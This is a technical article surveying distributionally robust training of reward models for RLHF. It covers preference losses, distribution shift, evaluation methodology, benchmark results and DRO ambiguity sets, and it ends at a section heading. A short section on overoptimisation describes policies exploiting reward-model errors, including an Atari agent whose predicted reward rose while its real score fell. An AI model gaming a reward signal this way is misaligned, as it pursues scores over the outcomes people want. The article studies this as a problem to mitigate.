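# Distributionally robust training of reward models: accuracy in and out of distribution, tail risk and calibration

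## What does a reward model learn, and how can its test data differ from its training data?

Distributionally robust training is a group of methods for building reward models that stay accurate on data unlike their training data. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a language model towards answers people like. The usual way to train a reward model is to minimise its average error over the training data. A robust method instead gives more weight to cases where the model's error is high, in the hope that the model will then be more accurate on unfamiliar data.

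### From comparisons to scores

A reward model learns from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For example, an annotator might see a request to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, read one answer about sunlight bouncing off air and another that recites an equation, and pick the first. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which a language model that has already learned to imitate example answers writes both candidates and annotators choose between them.

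The reward model is usually a language model with a small final layer added. The network takes the prompt and answer together as input, and the final layer turns the network's last internal state, a long vector, into a single score (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*). The network processes the two answers in a comparison separately, so the score of one does not depend on the other.

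The score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one is the margin. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952, turns the margin into a probability that the preferred answer wins:

P(preferred answer wins) = σ(margin) = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves them unchanged. A score of 4 therefore means nothing without the score of another answer to the same prompt. Strictly speaking, each prompt has its own Bradley–Terry model, and, as Hong and colleagues point out, the network replaces them all with a single set of parameters. Sharing parameters makes it possible to score answers to new prompts.

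Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(margin) = log(1 + exp(−margin))

| Margin | Implied probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Fall in loss per unit of extra margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart even when a comparison is ranked correctly, though more weakly as the margin grows. When the ranking is wrong, the loss grows almost linearly with the size of the error. A comparison with a margin of −10 has a loss of about 10, as much as about eighty comparisons with a margin of 2 combined.

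Average-loss training, also known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters that minimise the mean of these losses over all the training comparisons, with each comparison weighted equally. In a dataset made up of the three rows above, the mean loss is 0.98. The badly ranked comparison has a weight of one third but contributes 72 per cent of the loss, and a robust objective would increase its weight.

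People mostly judge the finished model by pairwise accuracy, the share of test comparisons with a positive margin. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margin, so margins of 0.1 and 5 both count as correct, although they imply probabilities of 0.52 and 0.99. A change in training can therefore alter the loss substantially without changing accuracy. Calibration, which is how well the implied probabilities match how often people choose each answer, is distinct from both loss and accuracy.

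### Two uses of the scores

In policy training, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts a language model, which this literature calls the policy, so that its answers earn higher scores. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, start from the common objective, which is to maximise the average, over prompts and the policy's own answers, of

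score − β · log( π(answer | prompt) / π_ref(answer | prompt) )

where π is the probability of the answer under the policy and π_ref its probability under a fixed reference model, often the policy's own starting point. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference, and the number β sets the price of moving.

The other use needs no further training. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe reward models as key both to training language models and to using them afterwards.

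Picking the best of several answers depends only on the order of the scores within one prompt, but policy training also depends on the size of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

### Direct preference optimisation and the implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It trains the policy straight on the comparisons, with the same logistic loss, and takes the margin from the policy's own probabilities. In the notation of Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, with x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one:

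margin = β · [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ]

Each of the two terms, multiplied by β, serves as a score for one answer, called the implicit reward. If training has made the preferred answer three times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer half as probable, the margin between their rewards is β · log 6. For β = 0.1, this margin is 0.18, which implies a preference probability of 54 per cent.

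An implicit reward can rank answers as a reward model can, but it seems to do so less well. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicitly trained reward model in tests with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues find the gap puzzling because the two can share data, loss and underlying language model and differ only in how they compute the score. They find the gap especially out of distribution, and conclude that it arises because the implicit reward relies more on superficial cues at the level of individual tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Much of the work on robust preference learning uses DPO, so its results are only indirect evidence about explicitly trained reward models.

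### Four ways for test data to differ

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training comparisons. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a source with different prompts, answers or preferences. These three differences correspond to the factors in Jian and Yang's factorisation of the probability of a labelled comparison: the probability of the prompt, the probability of the pair of answers given the prompt, and the probability of the label given the prompt and the pair. Each factor can change while the others stay the same.

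**New prompts.** A reward model trained on everyday chat requests may have to score solutions to mathematics problems. Mandal and colleagues consider this kind of case and want a tuned model to keep its performance when prompts differ markedly from those in training. New prompts do not always mean a distribution shift. Hong and colleagues test on prompts absent from training, but they get them by splitting one dataset at random, so the distribution stays the same. This test is mild and, in the terms above, still in-distribution.

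Test answers can come from different models than the training answers. In the same experiment, Hong and colleagues took their training answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers written by 17 language models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2. For one of the test sets, they kept the training prompts and had four other models, including Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, write new answers. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the preferences for both the training and test sets, so the standard of judgement stayed the same and only the style and quality of the answers changed.

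**Annotators with other preferences.** Suppose 60 per cent of the training annotators prefer the shorter of two answers, but only 40 per cent of the eventual users do. A reward model that fits the annotators' preferences perfectly scores the shorter answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, although most users prefer the longer one. More data from the same annotators would not fix this, because the right ranking is different for the two populations. Preferences may also drift over time within one population, which Mandal and colleagues mention as one reason for wanting robust methods.

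**A different rate of wrong labels.** Hurried annotators might record the wrong choice in 20 per cent of cases, while experts check every label in the test set. If careful judges would prefer an answer 90 per cent of the time, the hurried annotators will record it as the winner 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the time. This shrinks the margin that best fits the data from 2.2 to 1.0. Random errors weaken the recorded preference without reversing it, as long as they are equally likely in every comparison and their rate is below one half, whereas a real difference in taste can reverse it. Both affect the third factor, the label given the pair, and a dataset with one label per comparison offers no direct way to tell them apart.

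Jian and Yang divide distribution shift into three levels, for groups of users, prompts and preferences. Group-level shift covers a change in the mix of users, such as a larger share of programmers, which can alter prompts, answers and labels together. Preference-level shift includes both noisy labels and differing tastes. They hold the distribution of answer pairs fixed because an existing dataset comes with its pairs already chosen. This simplifies the mathematics but leaves out the case where answers come from another model.

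Most experiments on shifted data do not isolate one cause. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) train reward models on one preference dataset and test them on others in the same broad category, such as helpfulness. A model trained on the dataset HelpSteer3 loses a substantial part of its accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data. As Le and colleagues note, the datasets differ in prompts, answer styles and annotation procedures at once, so the drop has no single explanation. Their main experiments deliberately add a difference in label quality by using a smaller model to label the training comparisons for a larger one. Mandal and colleagues also test on whole datasets from other sources, although their stated concern is prompts. Such tests are closer to real use than Hong and colleagues' controlled split, but they make it harder to tell which shift a method has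 handled.

### Why policy training creates its own shift

One of these shifts arises even if users, prompts and annotators never change. The reward model learns from comparisons of answers that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable, so the model's answers become less like those in the comparisons. Some high scores are errors, and the algorithm has no way to separate them from deserved ones, so overrated answers become more probable along with good ones. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or declines. This is called overoptimisation. Picking the highest-scoring of many sampled answers also favours overrated answers, even though it doesn't change the language model.

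*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) already called for reward models that are accurate in situations the agent has never visited. It showed the need for this with Atari games, where a new agent trained against a frozen reward model earned more and more predicted reward while its actual game score fell sharply. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) and *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describe the same problem for language models.

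Ackermann and colleagues formalise this argument by comparing the parameters that minimise expected loss on the original model's answers with those that minimise it on the current policy's answers. The first set can do no better than the second on the current policy's answers, and usually does worse from the second policy update onwards. Training on more comparisons from the original model does not remove this difference. The argument assumes that the reward model is too simple to represent human preferences exactly. Such a model must make some errors, and minimising average loss puts them where the training data are sparse. If the model could represent the preferences exactly, one set of parameters would be best for every distribution of answers.

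The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the reference model, where the reward model's scores are more reliable, but also limits how far the policy can improve. Ackermann and colleagues propose also correcting the reward model by retraining it on the old comparisons. They weight each comparison by the probability of its two answers under the current policy divided by their probability under the original model. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter language model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent, as judged by a larger reward model.

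Only part of that gain comes from the reweighting. The method also changes the reference point of the KL penalty. In a comparison with a single random seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method raised it to 71.7 per cent. The weights were also very close to 1, because Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which turns a ratio of a million into a weight of about 1.01.

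Computing these weights requires knowing how the new data will differ from the training data. That information is available during policy training, because both models' probabilities are available, but not for next year's prompts or annotators from another country. Distributionally robust objectives are meant for cases where it is missing. They guard against a range of possible reweightings, called the ambiguity set, or, in the case of conditional value at risk (CVaR), against the fraction of comparisons with the highest loss. They still use only the original comparisons, and giving some of them more weight means giving the rest less. The question is whether this kind of training makes a reward model more accurate on shifted data, and how much accuracy it loses on data like its training data.

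## How is accuracy measured in and out of distribution, and how large is the gap?

Testing a robust method requires at least two accuracy measurements, one on data like the training data and one on shifted data, and a fair way to choose the method's settings. Researchers developed most of the rules for such tests on image and text classifiers.

### Four evaluation sets

A careful experiment sets aside four groups of comparisons that play no part in fitting the model.

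| Set | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation | Same as the training data | Choosing settings and deciding when to stop training |
| OOD validation | A different source | Making the same choices with a shift in view |
| ID test | Same as the training data | Measuring accuracy on familiar data, once all choices are final |
| OOD test | A third source | Measuring accuracy after a shift that nobody tuned for |

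The out-of-distribution validation and test sets should come from different sources, because otherwise tuning on the validation set amounts to tuning for the test set. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, follows this rule. In its wildlife dataset, for example, the training, validation and test photos come from separate sets of camera traps.

*Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy on in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) validation and test sets for classifiers that predict a star rating from the text of a review. On Amazon reviews, the ID sets contain further reviews by the 1,252 users in the training data, and each OOD set contains reviews by 1,334 new users. A classifier trained to minimise average loss scored 75.7 per cent on ID validation, 74.7 on ID test, 72.3 on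 OOD validation and 71.9 on OOD test. Average accuracy was therefore 2.8 points lower on the OOD test set than on the ID test set, but accuracy for the user with the lowest accuracy was 12 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in distribution.

The accuracy gaps in published benchmarks are not typical of distribution shifts in general. *WILDS* includes only datasets on which standard models lose a lot of accuracy out of distribution. Liu and colleagues found no drop in accuracy on an existing version of the Yelp review data, so they grouped users by the content of their reviews, trained on one group and tested on a dissimilar one.

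Subtracting OOD accuracy from ID accuracy can also mislead, because the two test sets may not be equally hard. *WILDS* gives the example of a model that finds wheat heads in photographs. If wheat grows more densely in the test region, the heads there are harder to detect, even for a model trained in that region. A better comparison keeps the test set fixed and replaces part of the training set with examples from the test region. On the wheat data, this raised accuracy from 49.6 to 63.3 per cent, so those 13.7 points come from the shift, not from harder photos.

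The same check would work for reward models. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on the ID test and 70 per cent on the OOD test, and adding comparisons from the new source to its training data raises the OOD score to 73 per cent. Most of the 10-point gap would then be due to the OOD comparisons being harder, perhaps because the answers are closer in quality or the annotators disagree more often.

### Choosing the radius or the tail fraction

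Robust objectives have a setting that controls how pessimistic they are. For objectives with an ambiguity set it is the radius ρ, which fixes how far from the training data the guarded-against distributions may lie. For CVaR it is the tail fraction α, the share of highest-loss comparisons whose mean loss training minimises. At ρ = 0 or α = 1, both methods reduce to average-loss training. The choice of data for picking ρ or α can decide the outcome of an experiment, as these invented accuracies show:

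| α | ID validation | OOD validation | ID test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average loss) | 80 | 70 | 79 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 72 | 78 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 71 | 75 | 69 |

Researchers who choose α on the ID validation set pick 1 and report that CVaR adds nothing. If they use the OOD validation set instead, they pick 0.5 and report that CVaR gains 1 point on the OOD test set but loses 1 point on the ID test set. Choosing α on the OOD test set itself leads them to pick 0.1 and report a gain of 3 points, but getting that gain requires labelled data from the new source.

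ID validation tends to favour the least robust setting, because average-loss training already optimises for the distribution the validation set comes from. OOD validation is better for choosing a robust setting, but it works only to the extent that its shift resembles the one in the test set.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photos, cartoons and sketches. One domain serves as the test set and the others as training data. They compared nine training methods, with twenty random settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

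They chose among the settings in three ways. Training-domain validation uses held-out data from the training domains, like ID validation. Leave-one-domain-out, a form of OOD validation, holds out each training domain in turn and picks the setting with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains. The third, which they call an oracle, picks the setting with the best accuracy on data from the test domain.

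| Data used to choose settings | Average loss, all datasets | Group DRO, all datasets | Average loss, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 65.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Hidden training domain | 63.8 | 61.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Group DRO minimises the loss on the domain where it is highest. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn features for which the same classifier is optimal in every domain. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the link between colour and label changes between domains. On this dataset, IRM is 0.2 points worse than average-loss training under the first rule and 11.7 points better under the last, although the candidate networks come from the same search. Averaged across all seven datasets, no method beat average-loss training by more than a point under any rule.

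Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They accept oracle results only if researchers label them as such and limit access to the test domain. They warn against comparing a method tuned on the test domain with a baseline tuned elsewhere. In the table, such a comparison would put IRM 18 points ahead instead of 0.2 points behind.

*WILDS* tunes on a separate OOD validation set, and robust methods did no better there. Group DRO scored below average-loss training on nine of the ten datasets, though in some cases by less than the variation between training runs. The exception was a dataset of online comments, where it raised accuracy for the demographic group with the lowest accuracy from 56 to 70 per cent. All the groups in that test set also appear in the training data, so the shift is a change in their proportions, which group DRO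 guards against. ID validation still remained common. *PGrad* (2023), a later method for the same problem, holds out 20 per cent of each training domain for validation and describes this as the popular setup.

Even with an OOD validation set, the best accuracy measure to maximise is not obvious. Liu and colleagues ranked 16 versions of a classifier by several measures on OOD validation data, and compared each ranking with the ranking by worst-group accuracy on OOD test data. On the Amazon reviews, the ranking by worst-group validation accuracy matched the test ranking least well, with a cosine similarity of 0.72. Ranking by a weighted average over several groups with low accuracy gave 0.85. Worst-group accuracy depends on few examples and often produces ties. A very small CVaR tail on a validation set should have the same weakness.

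### Reading OOD accuracy against ID accuracy

Models that are more accurate in distribution tend to be more accurate out of distribution too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained a larger network than most earlier work had used, with stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and minimised only the average loss. Their network beat the best published results of specialised methods on four datasets. On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, its accuracy was 67.5 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for the best specialised method. They infer that techniques that improve accuracy in distribution are also very effective out of distribution.

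A rise in OOD accuracy is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Suppose that, among ordinary reward models of different sizes, each extra point of ID accuracy comes with one extra point of OOD accuracy. A new method that gains 2 points on both test sets is a better way to train, but its OOD accuracy is no higher than that of a larger ordinary model with the same ID accuracy. Added robustness, often called effective robustness, is only the part of the OOD gain beyond what would be expected from the ID accuracy.

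The size of the gap can also mislead, because a model that guesses at random has no gap. For this reason, *reWordBench* (2025) pairs a measure of quality with the drop in reward models' accuracy when their inputs are transformed, for example by paraphrasing. A robust objective can shrink the gap merely by lowering ID accuracy while OOD accuracy stays the same. The model would then show some effective robustness, because its OOD accuracy would be higher than its reduced ID accuracy predicts, but users with shifted data would not benefit. A convincing result needs OOD accuracy higher than both that of a well-tuned average-loss model and the level predicted by the robust model's own ID accuracy.

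### Sampling error

Many differences between reward models are too small for their test sets. If a model ranks a share p of n independent comparisons correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and the true accuracy lies within about two standard errors of the measured one in 95 per cent of cases.

When two models face the same comparisons, most of the luck in the choice of comparisons affects both alike and cancels out. Only the comparisons on which they disagree matter. If b is the share that only the new model ranks correctly, and c the share that only the old one does, the difference in accuracy is b − c and its standard error is

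√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

For example, an old model might have an accuracy of 75 per cent and a new one 78 per cent, with b at 8 per cent and c at 5 per cent.

| | 200 comparisons | 3,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the 75 per cent | 3.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 95 per cent interval for the 75 per cent | 69.0 to 81.0 | 73.5 to 76.5 |
| Standard error of the 3-point gain, paired | 2.5 points | 0.7 points |
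| 95 per cent interval for the gain | −2.0 to 8.0 | 1.7 to 4.3 |

The new model wins 16 comparisons and loses 10 on the small set, which could easily be chance, but its 240 wins and 150 losses on the large set are unlikely to be. Ignoring the pairing would inflate the standard error of the gain to 4.2 points on the small set and 1.1 points on the large one. At the same rate of disagreement between the models, a 1-point gain would need about 5,200 comparisons to reach two standard errors.

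Choosing settings on the test set inflates reported accuracy, because the best score is partly due to luck. If twenty settings all had a true accuracy of 75 per cent and independent errors, the best score would be on average 5.7 points above the true accuracy with 200 test comparisons and 1.5 points above it with 3,000. Errors on a shared test set overlap, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can still exceed the gain a paper reports.

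These formulas leave out the variation between training runs, which can be larger than the error they measure. In *WILDS*, the OOD accuracy of identical training runs on a tumour-detection dataset had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. More test data would not reduce that spread, so comparing two training methods also requires several runs of each. The formulas also assume that the preference comparisons in the test set are independent. When many of them share a prompt, computing the error from the variation between prompts is safer.

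### Common test sets for reward models

**RewardBench** (Lambert et al., 2024) has 2,985 comparisons in four categories (ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning), so its overall sampling error is close to the right-hand column above. Many of its prompts come from older public test sets, so they risk overlapping with training data. Some categories also allow shortcuts. In the mathematics part, the preferred answers are reference solutions that people wrote and the rejected ones are wrong answers that a language model wrote, so a reward model could score well by recognising the style of each.

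RewardBench 2 (2025), the successor to RewardBench, uses new prompts from real users, most of them with one good answer and three bad ones. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The task itself is harder, so that drop doesn't measure a distribution shift. Random guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50, and a model that ranks the good answer above any one bad answer 75 per cent of the time would rank it above all three only 42 per cent of the time if its errors were independent.

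RM-Bench separately tests how sensitive a reward model is to content and to style. Each of its roughly 1,300 prompts has a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, both written in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons, the same style in normal ones, and the less elaborate style in hard ones. The gap between easy and hard accuracy therefore shows how much style affects the scores.

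HHH Alignment and MT Bench are much smaller. HHH Alignment has 221 comparisons that test whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers, so only large differences in accuracy can be distinguished from noise. MT Bench has more than 3,000 human judgements, but they cover six models' answers to only 80 questions, so the effective sample size for a claim about new prompts is much closer to 80 than to 3,000.

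Whether each of these sets is out of distribution depends on the training data, and none of them isolates one kind of shift.

### A controlled measurement

In their experiment with ArmoRM as the only judge, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons. They built four evaluation sets: one with familiar prompts and familiar answer models, one with only the prompts new, one with only the answer models new, and one with both new.

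Hong and colleagues report accuracy for the set with familiar prompts and models, and Kendall's τ for the other three. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings of the four answers to a prompt agree, and equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is (1 + τ)/2. The table uses this conversion to put all four sets on one scale. "Penalty" refers to the training method that Hong and colleagues propose.

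| Underlying language model | Training loss | Both familiar | New prompts | New answer models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Bradley–Terry | 81.3 | 80.8 | 75.6 | 75.3 |
| | With penalty | 81.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Bradley–Terry | 84.2 | 84.2 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| | With penalty | 84.2 | 84.2 | 78.1 | 77.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Bradley–Terry | 84.8 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
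| | With penalty | 84.9 | 85.1 | 82.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | Bradley–Terry | 85.0 | 85.3 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| | With penalty | 85.4 | 86.0 | 80.0 | 80.5 |

With the ordinary loss, accuracy falls by less than a point on new prompts and by 4 to 6 points when the answers also come from new models. Nearly all of the larger drop is due to the answers. Hong and colleagues conclude that preference datasets should include answers from many language models.

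But part of the gap may arise because the new models' answers are harder to rank. The new models are all small, so their answers may be closer in quality than those used in training, which came from models ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker systems. Training on some of the new models' answers, as *WILDS* recommends, would show whether difficulty contributes to the gap, but the experiment did not include this test.

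#### The explanation by hidden-state norms

Hong and colleagues trace the drop in accuracy to the length, or norm, of the vectors inside the network. The score is the product of the norm of the final layer's weights, the norm of the last hidden state, which is that layer's input, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The logistic loss always decreases as the margin grows, so training has to increase at least one of these three factors.

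In the experiments, the norm of the weights stayed near its starting value of 1. The gradient of the weights is proportional to the distance between the hidden states of the two answers, which is small at the start of training, and to σ(−margin), which shrinks as the margins grow. The distance between the hidden states did grow, but very unevenly, with a long tail of large values. Hong and colleagues argue that this uneven growth makes the model overconfident on its training data and unreliable on other data. They found that the typical norm also shifted when the prompts or answers were unfamiliar.

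Results with alternative losses give this account mixed support. A loss that pushes the scores apart harder lowered accuracy on all four sets. A hinge loss, which stops pushing once the margin reaches a fixed size, sometimes did slightly better than the ordinary loss on new answer models and sometimes did worse. Dividing the margin by the size of the two scores, which removes the influence of the norm, gave the worst results. So the norm seems to carry useful information as well as cause problems.

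#### The batch-wise penalty

The proposed remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds one term to the training loss:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · (mean score of all answers in the batch)²

A batch is the group of comparisons that training processes in one step, here 128, and λ is 0.001 in the main experiments. The penalty term fixes the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves open. Hong and colleagues say that it restrains extreme scores, which the formula does only indirectly. If every preferred answer in a batch scored 10 and every rejected one −10, the mean would be zero and so would the penalty. The term pushes all the scores in a batch in the same direction by the same amount. Hong and colleagues instead give a gradient proportional to each answer's own score, which would be correct for a penalty on the mean squared score.

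In the experiments, hidden-state norms varied much less when the penalty was used and stayed in a similar range on all four sets, so there is stronger evidence for the effect than for its explanation.

The gains hold up after accounting for ID accuracy. In a straight-line fit to the four Bradley–Terry models, each extra point of ID accuracy goes with about 1.2 extra points on the test set where both prompts and answer models are new, though four models are few for fitting a line. The penalty beats this prediction by 0.6 to 0.9 points for three of the language models and makes no difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. That test set has more than 10,000 prompts, so the choice of test data matters little, but the published results don't show how much the four training runs per model differed.

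*BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tested a related penalty on the scores of the two answers in each comparison but left it out of its standard recipe.

#### Results on RM-Bench and in policy training

Hong and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on Skywork's public preference data and tested them on RM-Bench. The row for λ = 0 is a reward model that Skywork had already published, so its training may differ from the others' in more than the value of λ.

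| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The strongest penalty raises accuracy by 7.9 points on hard comparisons and lowers it by 6.5 on easy ones, leaving the overall score unchanged. We would expect this if the penalty makes the reward model less sensitive to style but no better at judging content, since accuracy on the style-matched comparisons doesn't rise. The tradeoff may still be worthwhile, because Hong and colleagues cite evidence from RM-Bench's developers that hard accuracy is the best predictor of how well a policy trained with the reward model performs, and that easy accuracy barely predicts it.

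They also measured the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which these vectors vary. Without the penalty, it was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench, and with the penalty it was between 33 and 34 on both. They interpret the increase without the penalty as a sign of overfitting.

Policy training started from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and used RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt. The first runs used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models, and the model that had supplied the preferences scored the policy throughout training. This score stopped improving in the second half of training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalised one.

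In a second run, Hong and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter reward models, with λ = 0.001, and evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with reference answers, and the win rate is corrected for length. The win rate was 8.4 per cent with the ordinary reward model and 9.0 per cent with the penalised one. They describe this as a 7 per cent increase, which is relative; the absolute difference is 0.6 points. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 9 per cent has a standard error of about 1 point, so the two policies may be equally good. The effect on length is much clearer, as the average answer shrank by 39 per cent, from 2,180 to 1,337.

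## What do robust objectives and CVaR minimise?

A distributionally robust objective replaces the equal weights of average-loss training, 1/N for each of N comparisons, with the weights that make the model's loss highest within set limits:

minimise over the model's parameters: max over weights q in the ambiguity set of Σ qᵢ · lossᵢ

The weights are never negative and sum to 1. The ambiguity set usually contains all weightings, or more generally all distributions, within a distance ρ of the training data. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

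If the future distribution lies in the ambiguity set, the model's expected loss on it can't exceed the inner maximum. This guarantee applies to the loss, not accuracy, and doesn't hold when the future distribution lies outside the set. The worst-case weights depend on the model. As training lowers the loss on one comparison, weight moves to others, so a training program has to keep recomputing the weights.

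An example with ten comparisons shows how the choice of ambiguity set affects the weights. The model ranks eight correctly, one slightly wrong and one badly wrong.

| Margin | Loss | Average | Total variation, ρ = 0.2 | χ², ρ = 0.5 | KL, temperature 1 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 3 (two comparisons) | 0.049 | 0.10 each | 0.05 each | 0.04 each | 0.03 each | 0 |
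| 2 (two comparisons) | 0.127 | 0.10 each | 0.10 each | 0.05 each | 0.03 each | 0 |
| 1 (two comparisons) | 0.313 | 0.10 each | 0.10 each | 0.07 each | 0.04 each | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 3.049 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| **Weighted loss** | | 0.549 | 1.15 | 1.43 | 2.06 | 2.01 |

The settings in the column headings are on different scales, so the table shows where each objective puts weight, not which one is the most pessimistic in general.

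### Total variation sets

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. For weights on a fixed list of comparisons, it is half the sum of the absolute changes in weight, which equals the total weight moved from some comparisons to others. A radius of 0.2 therefore allows up to 20 per cent of the weight to move.

The most damaging move takes weight from the comparison with the lowest loss and gives it to the one with the highest. In the example, the first 0.1 comes from the comparison with margin 4 and raises the weighted loss by 0.1 × (3.049 − 0.018), or 0.303. The second 0.1 comes from the two comparisons with margin 3 and adds another 0.300, which brings the total from 0.549 to 1.15. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives the general rule for small radii: the worst-case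 loss is the mean loss plus ρ times the difference between the highest and lowest losses. (That paper measures the radius as the sum of the absolute changes, so its radius is twice the one used here.)

Only one comparison gains weight. The comparison with margin −0.5 is also ranked wrongly, but it stays at 0.10.

This set represents a future in which other comparisons replace up to a fraction ρ of the training comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues relate it to Huber's contamination model, in which a fraction of the sample comes from an arbitrary distribution. The full set allows replacements that appear nowhere in the training data. Practical methods use a restricted form that only allows weight to move among the observed comparisons, so its worst-case loss may be lower.

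Mandal and colleagues train a robust reward model by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss under the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the training comparisons. They mainly use total variation to measure this distance.

### χ² sets

The χ² divergence squares the changes in weight, so one large change uses up more of the radius than several small ones. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define it for N equally likely data points as

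D(q) = (1 / 2N) · Σ (N·qᵢ − 1)²

As long as no weight reaches zero, the worst weights rise in a straight line with the loss:

qᵢ = (1/N) · [ 1 + √(2ρ) · (lossᵢ − mean) / s ]

where s is the standard deviation of the losses. The worst-case loss is then the mean plus √(2ρ) · s. In the example, s is 0.877, so a radius of 0.5 gives 0.549 + 0.877 = 1.43.

Every comparison with an above-average loss gains weight in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the average. In the example, these are the comparisons with margins −3 and −0.5. The comparison with margin 0.5 loses a little weight because its loss of 0.474 is below average. At radii above 1.36, the formula would give the easiest comparison a negative weight, so its weight is held at zero and the calculation changes.

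A χ² set represents a change in the mix of comparisons that makes harder ones more common. When the radius is small, minimising the worst-case loss over this set amounts to minimising the average loss plus a penalty on how much the loss varies between comparisons.

Published radii are not always comparable. Kuhn and colleagues omit the factor ½ from the divergence, so a radius of 0.5 gives a worst-case loss of 1.17 in the example instead of 1.43.

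### Kullback–Leibler sets

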